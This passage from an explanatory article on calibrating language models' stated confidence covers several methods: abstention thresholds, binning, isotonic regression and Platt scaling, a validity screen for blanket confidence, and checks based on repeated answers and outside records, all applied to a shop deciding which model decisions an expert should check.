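Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which tested GPT-4o and three open models. They gave the models four-option questions and told them to abstain if their confidence was below a set percentage. The models abstained more as the percentage rose, and both stated confidence and token probabilities, measured beforehand, helped predict when they would abstain. The researchers also changed the internal activations associated with confidence in Google's Gemma 3. The model abstained 66.5 percent of the time when they pushed it hardest towards low confidence, and 7 percent when they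 pushed it hardest towards high confidence.

The difference may lie in the prompts. Kumaran and colleagues told the model the threshold, whereas Wang, Zhou and colleagues gave it a penalty from which it had to work the threshold out. The models and questions differed too. Even when given an explicit threshold, the models did not apply it precisely. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80 percent, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46 percent. The prompt written for GPT-4o produced very few abstentions in Gemma 3, and the researchers tried 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well. A shop is safer measuring how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, then using ordinary software to read the confidence and apply the threshold.

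### Recalibration

With enough judged decisions, the shop can replace each stated confidence with the accuracy it has observed at that confidence. The simplest method is to group the decisions into bins by stated confidence. Suppose the expert has judged 200 decisions in the band. Of the 120 at 95 or above, 12 are wrong (10 percent), and of the 80 between 90 and 94, 28 are wrong (35 percent). The error rate for the whole band is 20 percent, so a manager using only that figure would check all 200 decisions for 1,200 dollars. But only the lower bin is above the 15 percent threshold. Checking its 80 decisions costs 480 dollars, and the 12 errors left in the upper bin cost another 480, for a total of 960 dollars.

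Small bins give unreliable corrections. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical guide, requires at least ten answers per bin, but that is a bare minimum, because eight right answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy from 49 to 94 percent. A related method, isotonic regression, starts with the accuracy at each confidence level and merges neighbouring levels wherever a higher confidence has a lower accuracy, so the corrected values form steps that never go down as confidence rises.

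The alternative is a smooth curve. Platt scaling converts the stated confidence $c$ to log-odds, stretches and shifts them, and converts the result back:

$$\hat c = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, the curve takes the square root of the odds. A stated 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 3 to 1, or 75 percent, and a stated 99 becomes about 91. Because the curve has only two numbers to fit, it needs less data than a staircase. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) warns that binning and isotonic regression overfit easily on data sets of the size common in software engineering.

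*Wired for Overconfidence* compares the methods on small models, fitting each on half of the answers and testing it on the other half. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answering obscure trivia questions from PopQA, ECE fell from 0.568 to 0.147 with bins, 0.075 with isotonic regression and 0.008 with Platt scaling. On MMLU, Platt scaling cut the same model's ECE from 0.176 to 0.026, but bins raised it to 0.232. Isotonic regression can also make calibration worse when there is little to correct. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), it raised one model's calibration error on one data set from 0.005 to 0.026. The shop should therefore test any correction on decisions it did not use for fitting.

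None of these methods makes the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt curves for 22 combinations of model and task, and every curve rose throughout. A rising curve keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so a shop that has time to check only the 50 least confident decisions would check the same 50 as before.

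If nearly all answers have the same confidence, there is no ranking to preserve. When a model always writes 95 and is right 75 percent of the time, both bins and curves turn every 95 into 75. The shop then knows the model's average accuracy, which may be enough to decide whether to check everything or nothing, but it still can't pick out the bad decisions. This problem is common. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on a set of film-review sentences, and more than half were exactly 95. They got a finer scale by weighting the possible digits by their token probabilities, which requires a model that reveals those probabilities.

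Wu and colleagues' results show that stated confidence can match accuracy on average and still be of little use. Isotonic regression cut Llama 3.3's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.681 to 0.015 and raised its Behavioral Alignment Score from −2.97 to 0.024. But the model was right only 19.4 percent of the time, and attaching 19.4 percent confidence to every answer would have scored about 0.020 on the latter measure. Recalibration stopped the stated confidence from being harmful but left it barely more useful than the model's average accuracy.

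### Checking whether the number carries information

Cacioli's validity screen, first published in April 2026, checks for this problem before anyone calculates a calibration measure. The idea comes from personality testing, where psychologists check whether a respondent ticked "true" throughout before they interpret the scores. To use the screen, the tester chooses a confidence cutoff and sorts the answers into four groups by whether each is right or wrong and whether its confidence is high or low.

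The screen uses two shares from the formula for the high-confidence error rate. It rejects the signal as blanket confidence if $h_0$, the share of wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence, is 95 percent or more and its Wilson interval lies wholly above 90 percent. The signal may fail for the opposite reason if $h_1$, the share of right answers given with high confidence, is 50 percent or less, since the model would then withdraw at least half of its right answers. To pass, a model must also have an $h_1$ that exceeds its $h_0$ by more than chance would explain.

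Cacioli later corrected the study and withdrew its most striking results. The original version reported that DeepSeek-R1 was more confident when wrong than when right. This result came from 71 refusals, which the software had logged as confident answers and graded as errors.

In the corrected analysis of 33 models on MMLU, the median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91 percent of the questions. At a cutoff of 50, 24 of the 33 models failed the screen because hardly any answers fell below it. At cutoffs between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 passed. The shop should therefore screen at the cutoff it means to use. However, a model can pass even if its confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B passed at 95 with an AUROC of 0.505, where 0.5 is chance.

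To certify blanket confidence, the screen also needs at least 35 wrong answers if all of them have high confidence, and at least 139 if 95 percent do. At a task error rate of 25 percent, finding 35 errors requires judging about 140 decisions, including some from outside the band. A sample of 60 decisions is enough to estimate the error rate roughly but not to certify that the stated confidence is uninformative.

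### Repeated answers and outside checks

If the model's stated confidence is uninformative, the shop can ask the same question several times and accept the answer only if it stays the same. An engineer's informal test, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, did this with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The main question was a sports league's total playing time in one season, and each model answered it five times per run in separate conversations. The engineer had to switch off the chatbots' memory because it had made the answers artificially consistent.

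Stated confidence did not track accuracy. In one case, Gemini said it was 90 percent sure of a figure that was almost 30 percent off. But the stability of the five answers explained 94 percent of the variation in their average accuracy. Part of that relationship comes from how the test defined the two measures. If the true figure is 100 and the model answers 100 four times and 70 once, the one bad answer lowers both the average accuracy (to 94 percent) and the stability (to about 86 percent).

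If the model answers 130 all five times, its answers are perfectly stable but all wrong. A milder case involved a Finnish women's basketball league. GPT-5-mini had no reliable figure for the number of games in the season and repeatedly guessed too high, so its answers were more consistent than accurate. To check for such gaps in a model's knowledge beforehand, the engineer suggests turning off web search and asking an easy question on the same topic whose answer the user can look up. If the model can't answer it, the engineer advises against relying on the model for that topic.

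Asking the model more times doesn't remove the errors it makes consistently. Suppose that out of 100 returns the model reliably gets 70 right, makes the same mistake every time on 10, and guesses differently each time on the other 20. Accepting only consistent decisions removes the 20 guesses, but 10 of the remaining 80 (12.5 percent) are still wrong, whether the shop asks five times or fifty.

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. One method in *Pinocchio* (2026) draws five answers from a small Qwen model and uses the share that agree with the main model's answer as a confidence score. But models often share mistakes. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested shared mistakes when predicting their own success at coding.

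A check that doesn't rely on a model's beliefs avoids this weakness. The shop's software can look up the purchase date in the sales records and compare it with the warranty period, just as a programmer can run tests on a patch. Such checks cover only what someone has thought to test, and a wrong date in the records could cause both the model and the software to make the same error. The shop can measure any of these filters the same way it measures stated confidence: an expert judges a random sample of the decisions that pass and counts the errors.
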